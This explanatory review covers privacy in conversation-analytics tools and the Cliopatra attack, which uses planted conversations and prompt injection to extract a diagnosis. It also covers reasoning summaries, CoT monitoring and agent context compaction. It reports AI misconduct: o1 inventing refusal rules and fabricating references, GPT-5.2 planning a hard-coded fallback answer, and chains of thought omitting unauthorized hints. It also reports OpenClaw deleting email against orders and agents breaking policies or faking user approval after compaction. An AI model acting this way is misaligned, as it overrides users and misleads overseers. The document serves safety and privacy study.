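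3. A larger model reads a sample of 50 facets from the cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a short description. It too has instructions to leave out private information.
4. A model acting as auditor scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score too low.

A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual, and a score of 2 means it could identify a particular organization or small community. A score of 3, which Tamkin and colleagues consider acceptable, means the text narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. A score of 5 means the text has no identifying details.

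In the December 2024 tests, the auditor scored a sample of 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the individual summaries after the first layer. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

Clio kept a lot of useful information while doing this. On 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, it recovered the correct broad topic 94% of the time. Human reviewers found 96% of 200 sampled summaries accurate, and most of the faulty ones had omitted part of a long conversation. Clio also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, which would have been hard to spot one conversation at a time.

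The privacy figures depend on the auditor, because the same kind of model removed the bad descriptions and measured how many were left. Tamkin and colleagues tested the auditor on 1,237 examples and found it 98% accurate. But they had made the private examples by inserting fictional details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into clean descriptions. The test shows that the auditor recognizes insertions like these, but it gives much less reason to trust the auditor on a description like that of the surgeon, which contains nothing that looks like an identifier.

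### Copied identifiers

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether describing conversations in groups protects the people in them. Mehta planted recognizable strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations. Software grouped the conversations and described each group by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 groups that contained planted strings, 50 had at least one in their published description.

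That result was almost inevitable, because if more than half the conversations contain a planted string and the description quotes conversations, most descriptions will contain one. Nearly every group's description exposed somebody, but only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) appeared, so most individuals in the test stayed hidden.

Mehta then published only groups with at least 25 conversations and ran a pattern-matching redactor over the descriptions. No planted strings leaked, but the redactor's patterns included their format, so this mainly confirms that pattern matching works on strings whose format the designer already knows. The number of published groups also fell from 54 to 32.

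*CanaryBench* is a fair warning about analytics tools that show sample quotations, but it used no language model and did not test Clio, whose models write descriptions in their own words. Mehta points out that pattern matching would miss a person described in different words, and a second team tested Clio's design for that weakness.

### Extracting a diagnosis from Clio's summaries

In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio from its published description and tried to extract one person's illness from its output. They used 1,000 real conversations from a public collection and added 100 invented medical conversations as targets. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to infer which of 47 diseases the target had. The attacker could also add conversations to the pool, as anyone with a chatbot account can.

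Before attempting any attack, the team measured what the first layer let through. With Claude models, the extracted facet still contained the person's gender in 53% of the medical conversations, the disease in 49%, a symptom in 27% and the age in 22%. Alibaba's Qwen models kept the disease in 73%. An instruction can easily list names and addresses as details to leave out, but it makes sense for a summary of a medical question to mention the condition.

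The planted conversations were written to make Clio group them with the target's conversations and to steer the summarizing model through prompt injection. The table gives the results for four model families.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Facets that kept the disease | Correct answers, including guesses | Targets for which the attacker found an answer | Found answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
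| Qwen | 73% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 39% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 51% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 49% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The third column includes cases in which the attacker found nothing and guessed from the age, gender and symptom. Guessing alone was right 22% of the time, so the attack with Claude models did 17 percentage points better than guessing. The last two columns are more worrying because they describe a simpler attack that answers only when it finds the answer in the published descriptions. With Claude models, it answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right about all of them.

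In a separate test, the attacker also recovered secret access keys, which Clio's instructions plainly forbid, from 56 of 100 conversations about building apps. Those conversations included a request for the model to reproduce the key exactly, which probably helped the key survive the first layer.

Larger pools gave much better protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed fell from 26% in a pool of 1,000 conversations to 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. Real studies with Clio have used 250,000 conversations or more. Even an average of 2% or less is little help to the people whose diagnoses are revealed.

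### Why the later layers missed it

Annamalai and colleagues ran the auditor separately on 163 cluster descriptions from which they had confidently extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top score of 5. A stronger Claude model used as the auditor also flagged none. The auditor's explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or locations, that age and gender are common facts, and that the conditions were generic.

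A description of a 52-year-old woman with chest pain fits thousands of people, so it is acceptable on Clio's privacy scale. The same description becomes a disclosure when a reader who wants to learn a particular woman's diagnosis already knows that she is 52, had chest pain and used the chatbot. The auditor is given only the description, so it can't account for what the reader already knows.

A minimum cluster size protects people only if the conversations in a cluster come from many different people. If an attacker supplied most of them, the cluster meets the minimum, but its description can still be about the one real user in it. Grouping by similarity normally hides individuals among others like them, but here it puts the planted text in the same cluster as the target's.

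The layers had correlated weaknesses because the extracting model, the summarizing model and the auditor all treated private information mainly as names and other obvious identifiers. A diagnosis that got past the first was therefore likely to get past the others. The attack could also be disguised so that its results would have looked mostly harmless to a human reviewer. In the disguised version, at most 15% of the relevant descriptions mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms, but the answers the attacker found were still all correct.

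The experiment was easier than attacking the live service in some ways. The local copy enforced only a minimum number of conversations. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so a real attacker would have to control many of them. The main tests also assumed that every planted conversation would be analyzed, but Clio analyzes a random sample of a very large volume of traffic.

### Anthropic's response

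Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. According to their paper, the company acknowledged the risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and described fixes it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive content in the first and third layers and tighter access to Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* that three outside research groups had used the system, now called Anthropic Insights. The cluster descriptions the groups received were also published. The researchers never saw conversations, and Anthropic's staff read every description before releasing it.

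The company also commissioned an audit from a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the auditors had two weeks, the published descriptions and $1,000 in Claude credit. The company's threat model, which lists the attacks the system should withstand, assumes an intruder who can use the open web, social media, public records and the most capable AI models. Such an intruder could have an AI agent search the web for people who match a description. The auditors could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to change how it generates descriptions.

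This is the best evidence in Clio's favour, because it concerns real data and outsiders trying to break the protection. It doesn't rebut *Cliopatra*, because the auditors worked from descriptions Anthropic had already produced and could not plant conversations beforehand. According to the threat model, that attack is possible but far too difficult for the reward. Anthropic publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, and planted conversations would have to survive random sampling, the minimum sizes and both automated and human review.

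Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and the people they talk to may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already create accounts in bulk. Nobody has shown the attack working on the live system, and a large random sample would defeat most attempts. But privacy then depends on the attack being hard to carry out, and it may become easier as AI agents simplify running many accounts.

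### Privacy guarantees that do not rely on a model's judgment

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what an analyst publishes. Let x and x′ be two collections of conversations that differ by a single conversation, and let M be the process that turns a collection into published results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results E:

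Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the published results would have been almost equally likely without your conversation, so they can reveal little about it, whatever the reader already knows. The process achieves this by adding random noise to the counts and other quantities it computes.

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system like Clio with this guarantee. It groups conversations with a noisy clustering method, has a model choose up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes each description from the most frequent keywords alone. That model is not given the conversations, so a prompt injection in one cannot make it repeat private text.

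The noise makes the results less detailed. The privacy budget in the table is the sum of the budgets for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list. The last column gives the share of topics the system found, out of those found by a version of Clio without formal privacy.

| Total ε | Largest factor by which one conversation can change a result's probability (e^ε, ignoring δ) | Topics found |
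|---|---|---|
| 17 | about 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | about 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | about 150 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting has a weak formal privacy guarantee, and it cut the number of topic clusters from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically drops some kinds of conversation. A judge model preferred the surviving descriptions to the non-private ones 62 to 70% of the time, although it gave both kinds very low scores when it rated them separately.

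The second column is a worst-case limit, and real attacks may achieve much less. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on *Urania* with ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases they extracted were correct, compared with 100% in the same test against Clio. The noise sometimes put the wrong disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. At ε = 50, the attack on the Qwen version was again always right. Peter Kairouz is an author of both papers, so the comparison is not independent.

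A much larger data set makes stricter privacy practical. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) used *Urania* at Google to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. Its total ε was at most 0.04 and its δ was zero, which means one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most about 4%. The study still produced roughly 800 clusters, with titles as specific as restaurant menus and organic chemistry diagrams.

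Noise matters less for larger clusters because it does not grow with the data. If an analyst used a privacy budget of 0.04 on a single count, the noise would typically be around 25 conversations. That hardly affects a cluster of 2,500, which is about the average in Google's study, but it is larger than a cluster of 20. The study also left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations and did not measure which topics it had missed. Marketing researchers can accept that loss, but a safety team looking for a new kind of misuse may need to see those small clusters.

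The guarantee also applies only to single conversations, and most people have many. For someone with 50 conversations in Google's sample, the limit rises to ε = 2, which is a factor of about 7 (e²). Liu and colleagues list protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that one user's conversations can affect the clustering and several statistics that depend on it.

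Privacy of either kind makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic warns researchers that its cluster descriptions tend to overstate problems, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". A model asked to criticize every conversation will find something to criticize in each one. Researchers would normally check such labels against the conversations, but the system exists to prevent anyone from reading them. Anthropic partly gets around this by having researchers test their questions on public conversations first, but some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

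### When the block is the disclosure

Readers can sometimes deduce withheld information from what is published. Suppose a study reports that 70% of the 100 conversations in a cluster showed low frustration and 29% medium, but omits the "high" category because it is too small. A reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. This example comes from Anthropic's threat model, under which such deductions are a privacy harm only if they lead to a fact about an identifiable person or group.

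The problem is more serious for filters that protect training data. Language models sometimes memorize passages from their training text, so some services block any output that matches that text. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that such a filter can reveal whether a passage was in the training text, which the model alone might not. An exact filter guarantees that any passage the system outputs was not in the training text. If the system does not produce a passage that the model would almost certainly have written, that passage was very probably in the training text.

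A filter can still leak what it blocked when it replaces the text without saying so. One design substitutes the next most likely word so that the user sees no refusal, but an observer can notice that the expected word is missing.

The filter can expose text the model never learned, because it checks outputs against the complete training text. Debenedetti and colleagues added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to a simulated filter's list without training the model on them, and recovered about 90% of the keys. They also used the filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to estimate that its training data ended in October 2021. Copilot's filter appears to match text approximately, so it may block text that isn't in the training data, but the overall pattern of blocks was clear enough to estimate the date.

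A block reveals more when the filter's criterion is more secret. A classifier that refuses questions about nerve agents reveals a policy that is largely public. But a company's redactor that removes the names on a confidential client list could reveal the list, since anyone who can submit names can see which ones disappear. A related question is how much of a hidden chain of thought a reader can recover from what the service shows.

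Debenedetti and colleagues also found that a filter can undo a formal privacy guarantee. Removing duplicates from training data before differentially private training lets one person's record affect whether another's stays in, so the guarantee no longer holds as stated. The privacy calculation has to include the filtering step. *Urania*, published two years later, does this for its minimum cluster size by adding noise to each cluster's size before comparing it with the minimum. The guarantee then also covers what a reader could learn from a cluster's absence.

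## Summaries of hidden reasoning

A reasoning summary is meant to inform readers about text that the provider has chosen to hide from them, so the summarizer must also redact. It can reveal too much, misdescribe the reasoning, or decline to summarize it. OpenAI has published tests of whether its summaries contain harmful text, but those tests do not measure the summaries' accuracy.

### From full text to summary

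A separate model summarizes the upstream model's chain of thought as it is generated, and the service streams the summary to the reader. The upstream model never receives the summary and answers from its full reasoning. When a conversation continues, Anthropic's service gives recent Claude models their original reasoning back. Unlike an error in compaction, an inaccurate summary can therefore mislead the reader without affecting the answer.

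ChatGPT began showing summaries of hidden reasoning in 2024, with OpenAI's o1 models. OpenAI (2024) says in its *OpenAI o1 System Card* that it trained the summarizer not to produce disallowed content. Anthropic at first showed the full chain of thought, as with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025. When it launched Claude 4 that May, it said in *Introducing Claude 4* that a smaller model would condense long thought processes, but that this was needed only about 5% of the time because most were short enough to display in full. By October 2025, Anthropic's documentation described a summary as the normal result for Claude 4 models.

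| Time | Models | What a developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | The full chain of thought |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 | The full text if it is short (about 95% of cases), otherwise a summary |
| October 2025 | Claude 4 and 4.5 | A summary, with the full text available through the sales team in rare cases |
| Late 2026 | Claude 5 and later | No reasoning text by default, a summary on request, never the full text |

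The current rules hide the chain of thought, and if a developer asks one of the newer models to spell out its reasoning in the answer instead, the service may refuse. Several of these models also write short progress notes between an agent's steps for the person watching, but developers receive only summaries of these notes.

Other companies differ in how much reasoning they reveal. *Beyond Training* (2026), an overview of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that OpenAI's developer interface returns only summaries. Google displays the full reasoning in a web console but does not return it to programs. The overview also describes Claude's raw reasoning as available on request, which Anthropic's current documentation contradicts. Claude's summaries are easy to mistake for raw reasoning because they arrive in a field called "thinking" and can be written in the first person, with phrases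 such as "Let me break this down".

### Why providers hide the original

Anthropic's stated reason for summarizing its models' reasoning is "preventing misuse". A model may work through dangerous information while deciding to refuse a request, so the chain of thought can be harmful even when the answer is not. Providers also want to stop competitors from distilling their models, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A full chain of thought gives a competitor much more to imitate than an answer does.

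Hiding a model's reasoning has not fully protected it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes how researchers recovered hidden reasoning from the interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and disclosed the problem to the providers. In one recovered passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 copied a user's secret access key while deciding not to repeat it in the answer. The researchers also recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials from logs that developers had shared publicly. The developers could not have noticed these secrets before sharing the logs, because the providers had hidden the reasoning from them.

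Raw reasoning can also be hard to read. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares how three models write out the same steps. To check a division, Claude Opus 4.8 splits the multiplication into two parts and sums them, while GPT-6 Astra runs the numbers together and writes "yes". A summarizer that turns such notes into full sentences helps the reader, but it has to guess at what the notes leave out.

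### What users lose

Users pay for the full hidden reasoning even when they see only a summary. In May 2025, Willison, in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, called it frustrating that Anthropic charges for the full chain of thought and not for the summary. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Depending on the prompt setting, the models used 1,700 to 3,500 tokens on hidden reasoning and 1,000 to 1,300 on the visible answer. The reasoning summaries were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under the three settings. The researchers did not grade the summaries because even a complete one might not accurately reflect the reasoning.

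A developer may also lose the information needed to fix a fault. OpenAI gives an example in which a user asked o1 for a study plan, apparently for a university application. In the chain of thought, the model concluded that writing the plan would be a kind of academic "doping", and the user received a one-line refusal. A developer who could read the original reasoning would see that the model had invented a rule, and could correct it with a sentence in the prompt. A developer who had only a summary would learn the reason for the refusal only if the summarizer had kept it.

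OpenAI used another model to look for deception in 102,443 chains of thought from o1-preview. That model flagged 91 cases (0.09%) in which o1-preview invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In another 43 (0.04%), o1-preview made something up, such as a reference, although its chain of thought contained evidence that the information was fabricated. These shares are small, but a user who relies on a fabricated reference would want to know that it isn't real.

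In a similar case from the recovered reasoning, a user asked GPT-5.2 for a program that would find the factors of 15 from the measurements of a simulated quantum circuit. The model considered returning 3 and 5 whatever the circuit produced, then planned to use the measurements but fall back on 3 and 5 if they failed. A summary that described only the circuit design would be accurate, but it would omit the fallback, which the user most needed to check.

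### Safety tests of the summarizer

OpenAI tested the reasoning summaries of o1-preview, whose summarizer it reused for o1. When it sent the model a standard set of forbidden requests, 0.06% of completions had disallowed content in the summary but not in the answer. It also tried to make the model recite its training data, and found no improper recitation in the summaries.

OpenAI treats the 0.06% as harmful content that the summarizer introduced. Comparing the summary with the answer cannot establish this, because the content may have come from the chain of thought. For example, a model might recall how to make a poison in its chain of thought, then refuse to explain it in its answer. A summary that repeated the recipe would be faithful to the chain of thought but would still count as a failure, as it should in a safety test.

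The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which covers two models released in 2025, uses a different measure, the share of outputs that do not violate OpenAI's policy. The summarizer scored 0.95 on the standard refusal test, so about 5% of its summaries violated the policy. The models' answers violated it less often, at about 0.2% for o3 and 1.2% for o4-mini, based on a simple average over the card's categories.

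If the summaries and answers came from the same prompts, at least about 4% of them must have produced an unacceptable summary alongside an acceptable answer, far above the 0.06% for o1-preview. OpenAI may have changed the prompts or the grading between the two tests, so the difference does not prove that the summarizer got worse. The test also consists of forbidden requests, so harmful summaries should be much rarer in ordinary use.

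None of these figures measures how faithful the summaries are to the reasoning, because a summarizer that wrote "The model considered the request" every time would get a perfect score on all of them.

### Two gaps between the model and the reader

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the model's internal computation, the chain of thought it writes, and the processed version that a provider releases. Information can go missing between the computation and the chain of thought, and again between the chain of thought and the summary. Let H be the computation, C the chain of thought and S the summary. If the summarizer learns about the computation only from the chain of thought, then:

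I(H; S) ≤ I(H; C)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality means that a summary cannot reveal more about the computation than the chain of thought does. A better summarizer can preserve more of the chain of thought, but it cannot recover reasoning that the model left out.

Models leave important things out of their chains of thought. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic gave models hints to the answers and checked whether their chains of thought mentioned the hints they had used. Claude mentioned the more worrying hints, such as information obtained through unauthorized access, 41% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned them 19% of the time. If a summarizer kept 80% of Claude's mentions, a reader would learn about the hint in about 33% of cases. A perfect summarizer would raise this only to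 41%.

A model's chain of thought can also be a poor guide to its reasoning when the model has no reason to hide anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on grade-school mathematics, with nothing pushing them to conceal anything, and found that they often reached correct answers through invalid written reasoning, especially on harder problems.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint-based tests treat incomplete accounts as false. A model's computation runs through many parts of the network at once, so any account in sentences leaves something out. When a hint test marked chains of thought as unfaithful, other measures rated more than half of them faithful in some models. Letting the models use more compute to answer also made them mention the hints much more often. This is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive,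 but even an innocent omission of the unauthorized access leaves out something the reader needs to know.

Summaries may omit more as models improve, because a summarizer has less to work with when the upstream model writes down less of its reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning".

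### Comparing summaries with the original

Li and colleagues warn that a summarizer may remove signs of doubt, abandoned attempts and self-corrections, which a reader needs to judge how confident the model was. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test any provider's summaries. Such a test requires both the original reasoning and the summary, and outsiders normally have only the summary.

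*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* makes a small direct comparison between summaries and the original reasoning, which its researchers had recovered. Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as its summaries. The researchers inspected 18 pairs of summaries and originals from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary kept only the model's closing remarks about formatting.

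In 9 of the 18 Opus originals, the model stated its answer before deriving it. A summary of such a text can present the later check as if it were the way the model found the answer. One of the paper's examples shows why this matters, although the tidy version there is the model's answer and not a summary. The question concerns a professor who walks between home and office with a limited number of umbrellas, and asks on what fraction of trips the professor gets wet. The hidden reasoning opens with a formula from memory:

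fraction of trips wet = q / (n + q)

In this formula, n is the number of umbrellas and q is the chance that it does not rain. The formula is wrong, since it gives 1/(n + 1) even when the chance of rain is almost zero. The model then set out to verify it. The visible answer begins by setting up the calculation from scratch and does not mention the remembered formula. A reader of the original reasoning would know to check the result especially carefully.

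Thirty-three pairs are too few to estimate how often summaries mislead, but the comparison shows that summaries can omit nearly everything of substance. The safety tests could not have detected such omissions.

### Evidence from shortened reasoning

A larger experiment gives indirect evidence about what is lost when reasoning gets shorter. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to think in fewer words. The models wrote the shorter text themselves, without a summarizer. The researchers compared the original models with 15 trained versions, which varied in training method and length limit.

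They measured faithfulness by asking whether a chain of thought helps another model predict what the first model will answer to a similar question. If the predictor is right a share a_no of the time without the chain of thought and a_cot with it, then:

faithfulness = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

For example, if reading the chain of thought raises the predictor's accuracy from 60% to 72%, the predictor has gained 12 of the 40 available points, so the score is 30%.

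The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions. In Olmo3-7B, one method shortened the reasoning by about 70% and cut the score from 38.4% to around 21%. But a version of Qwen3-8B wrote 65% less and its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Most of the losses occurred because the trained models answered less consistently, which makes them harder to predict however well they explain themselves. This cause does not apply to summaries, because a summarizer leaves the upstream model's answers unchanged.

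The team's other, more relevant measure was how well a monitor reading only the chain of thought could judge whether a misleading influence added to the question had changed the answer. When the influence was the user's own opinions, the monitor did almost as well with reasoning up to 70% shorter. When it was a sentence in a medical question pointing to a wrong diagnosis, most versions lost little, but the tightest length limit caused a large drop in the monitor's score for all three models, including a fall from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B, where 1 is perfect.

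The shortened texts hid the influence in two ways. Among responses in which Qwen3-8B followed the misleading sentence, the monitor judged that the model had ignored it in 40% under the tightest limit, compared with 6% before training. Cases in which Qwen3-4B mentioned the sentence but presented it as confirming a conclusion reached on medical grounds rose from 11% to 37%. This resembles a summary that presents a check as a derivation, because both include the relevant fact but mislead the reader about its role.

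The size of the drop depended more on the percentage by which the text had been shortened than on how many words remained. A Claude summary at a fifth of the original length is proportionally shorter than many of the texts that lost information in this experiment. However, a summarizer works from a finished text and could keep the one sentence that matters, while a model trained to be brief may never write that sentence. The experiment therefore suggests which details to look for in a summary, but not how often a summarizer drops them.

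### Summaries as evidence about a model

Researchers sometimes use summaries as data about how a model thinks. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's summaries at low and high reasoning effort settings, checking each for 11 features, such as concern about whether a reference is authentic. Among summaries of 51 to 100 tokens, the median summary had six features at low effort and two at high effort.

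The model may have considered fewer things at high effort, or the summarizer may have dropped more of a longer chain of thought to fit it into the same space. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using only the summaries. Any study that compares summaries across settings or models has the same problem, since a provider can also change the summarizer without changing the model.

Outside safety testers have worked with similar limits. When Apollo Research tested o1 for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers or users do not share, the hidden chain of thought was not available. Apollo had to prompt o1 for brief accounts of its reasoning. OpenAI's monitors can read the original chain of thought, and the company reports that monitors with this access are substantially more informative than those that see only a model's actions and final answers.

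Releasing the original reasoning would let outsiders check the summaries, but it would not guarantee good oversight. Li and colleagues had open models analyse computer code for security flaws, then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the full reasoning, the code and the correct answer. The jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted an explanation of a security flaw that could not work as described, and only human reviewers rejected it.

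## Summaries of an agent's own history

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that works for hours exceeds this limit, because every file it opens and every command it runs adds text to its history. Compaction replaces that history with a summary, usually written by the agent's own model. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent may do what the user told it not to do.

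### How compaction repeats

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the loop behind popular agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI:

1. The agent sends its history to the model, carries out the action the model requests, and adds the result to the history.
2. When the history nears a set limit, such as 95% of the context window, a model summarizes it.
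3. The summary replaces the history, and the agent continues working.
4. When the history nears the limit again, a model summarizes all of it, including the previous summary.

Let M(t) be the summary from the t-th compaction, H(t) the history added since the one before, and S the summarizer. Then, starting from an empty M(0):

M(t) = S(M(t−1), H(t))

The user's first instructions are in H(1). If M(1) omits one of them, the summarizer makes M(2) from M(1) and H(2), and neither contains it. The same is true of every later summary. The instruction can come back only if the user repeats it, the agent reads it in a file, or the software adds it from a separate store. Even a fairly careful summarizer will therefore lose instructions over a long session. If an instruction has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten.

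Most agents keep a full log on disk, but they don't make each new summary from it because that would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes, and the agent would have to do it again for every user query.

The summarizer also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need, and a prose summary is a poor place to store anything the agent must remember exactly. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that all later questions would ask whether an item was on the list. Even so, the answers after compaction were barely better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same amount of space.

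### Why prohibitions disappear

In its standard compaction prompt, Anthropic asks for whatever would help the agent continue, including the state of the task, the next steps and lessons learned. A rule such as "don't touch the payment code" is none of these. The user typically states it once, near the beginning, and if the agent obeys, the history contains no resulting event for the summarizer to record. A request for a new button, by contrast, results in code that the agent can find in its files even if the summary omits the request.

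Models summarizing a long history are more likely to drop rules that were stated early. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed the same rules at different points in histories of 100,000 tokens. When the open model gpt-oss-120b summarized one set of these histories, it kept 36% of the rules placed in the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the latest message. The researchers think this happens because the request to summarize comes at the very end, next to the latest messages. When they halved the length of the history, retention from the first message rose to 59%, while retention from the latest message hardly changed.

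Training doesn't necessarily correct this. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, notes that a reward for completing the task supervises the summaries only indirectly. An agent that forgets a prohibition and finishes the task can still earn the full reward, unless the scoring also checks for violations.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, had started deleting her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during compaction. It ignored several messages telling it to stop, and she had to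 run to the computer it was working on.

The explanation comes from Yue, and nobody appears to have published the agent's summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single press report of her account. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one.

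Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's compaction prompt and an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in total. Compaction started at 100,000 tokens, so the agent could not read the whole inbox without compaction. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. After compaction, a scripted user wrote messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

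In one session, the agent followed the instruction until its history was compacted. The summary left out the instruction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

| Stage | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After compaction, rule in the summary | 25 | 2 |
| After compaction, rule missing from the summary | 75 | 28 |
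| After compaction, user repeats the rule | 100 | 13 |

The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary had lost the rule and in 8% of the sessions where the summary had kept it. The team continued each of 20 summaries five times, and only five of those summaries kept the rule, so the comparison is less precise than the session counts suggest. The experiment also had no control group that continued from the same point with the full history, so some deletions might have happened without summarization.

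Repeating the rule cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. In some of these sessions, the summary still described the job as deletion, so the agent had conflicting accounts of what the user wanted.

### Retention in long histories

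In a larger test, Wang and colleagues measured how often summaries keep "side constraints", which are instructions about how to carry out a task that continue to apply as the session goes on. They wrote 15 constraints, such as using metric units or showing a draft before sending it, and added each to 50 long histories, giving 750 cases per condition. A model judged whether each summary still contained the constraint. A human checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with all of them.

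| Summarizer and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline average of 17% retention includes two methods that use no summarizing model and kept almost nothing. The six results for GPT-5.4-mini average about 50%, although the team tested it on longer histories and with 300 cases per condition. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints, which probably explains its advantage on tool use and research.

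The chat histories are artificial: each joins about 128 separate conversations. A summarizer could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date, although the test rules explicitly applied to the whole session. The team therefore also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (bug reports and requests for software projects), along with the work of the agents that handled those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. This test did not include GPT-5.4-mini.

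Agents can break a rule in a long session even when compaction hasn't removed it from their history. Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an answer that followed the rule and one that broke it. In the tool-use histories, it chose correctly 46% of the time without the rule and 65% of the time with the rule at the start of the full history. Placing the rule after the summary, just before the question, raised this to about 98%, so a reminder in the right place helps more than avoiding compaction.

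### What agents do without the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents then take the forbidden action. Each session begins with a policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work follows, and then the user requests something the policy forbids. The test has nine tasks, and a program checks whether the agent's final action violates the policy. Chen ran 1,323 sessions with seven models under seven conditions.

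No model broke a rule when it had the full history. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of sessions, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Across five of the models, including sessions in which planted text attacked the summary, violations occurred in none of the 90 cases where the rule survived compaction and 38% of the 315 cases where it did not. When Chen gave the models no policy, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time.

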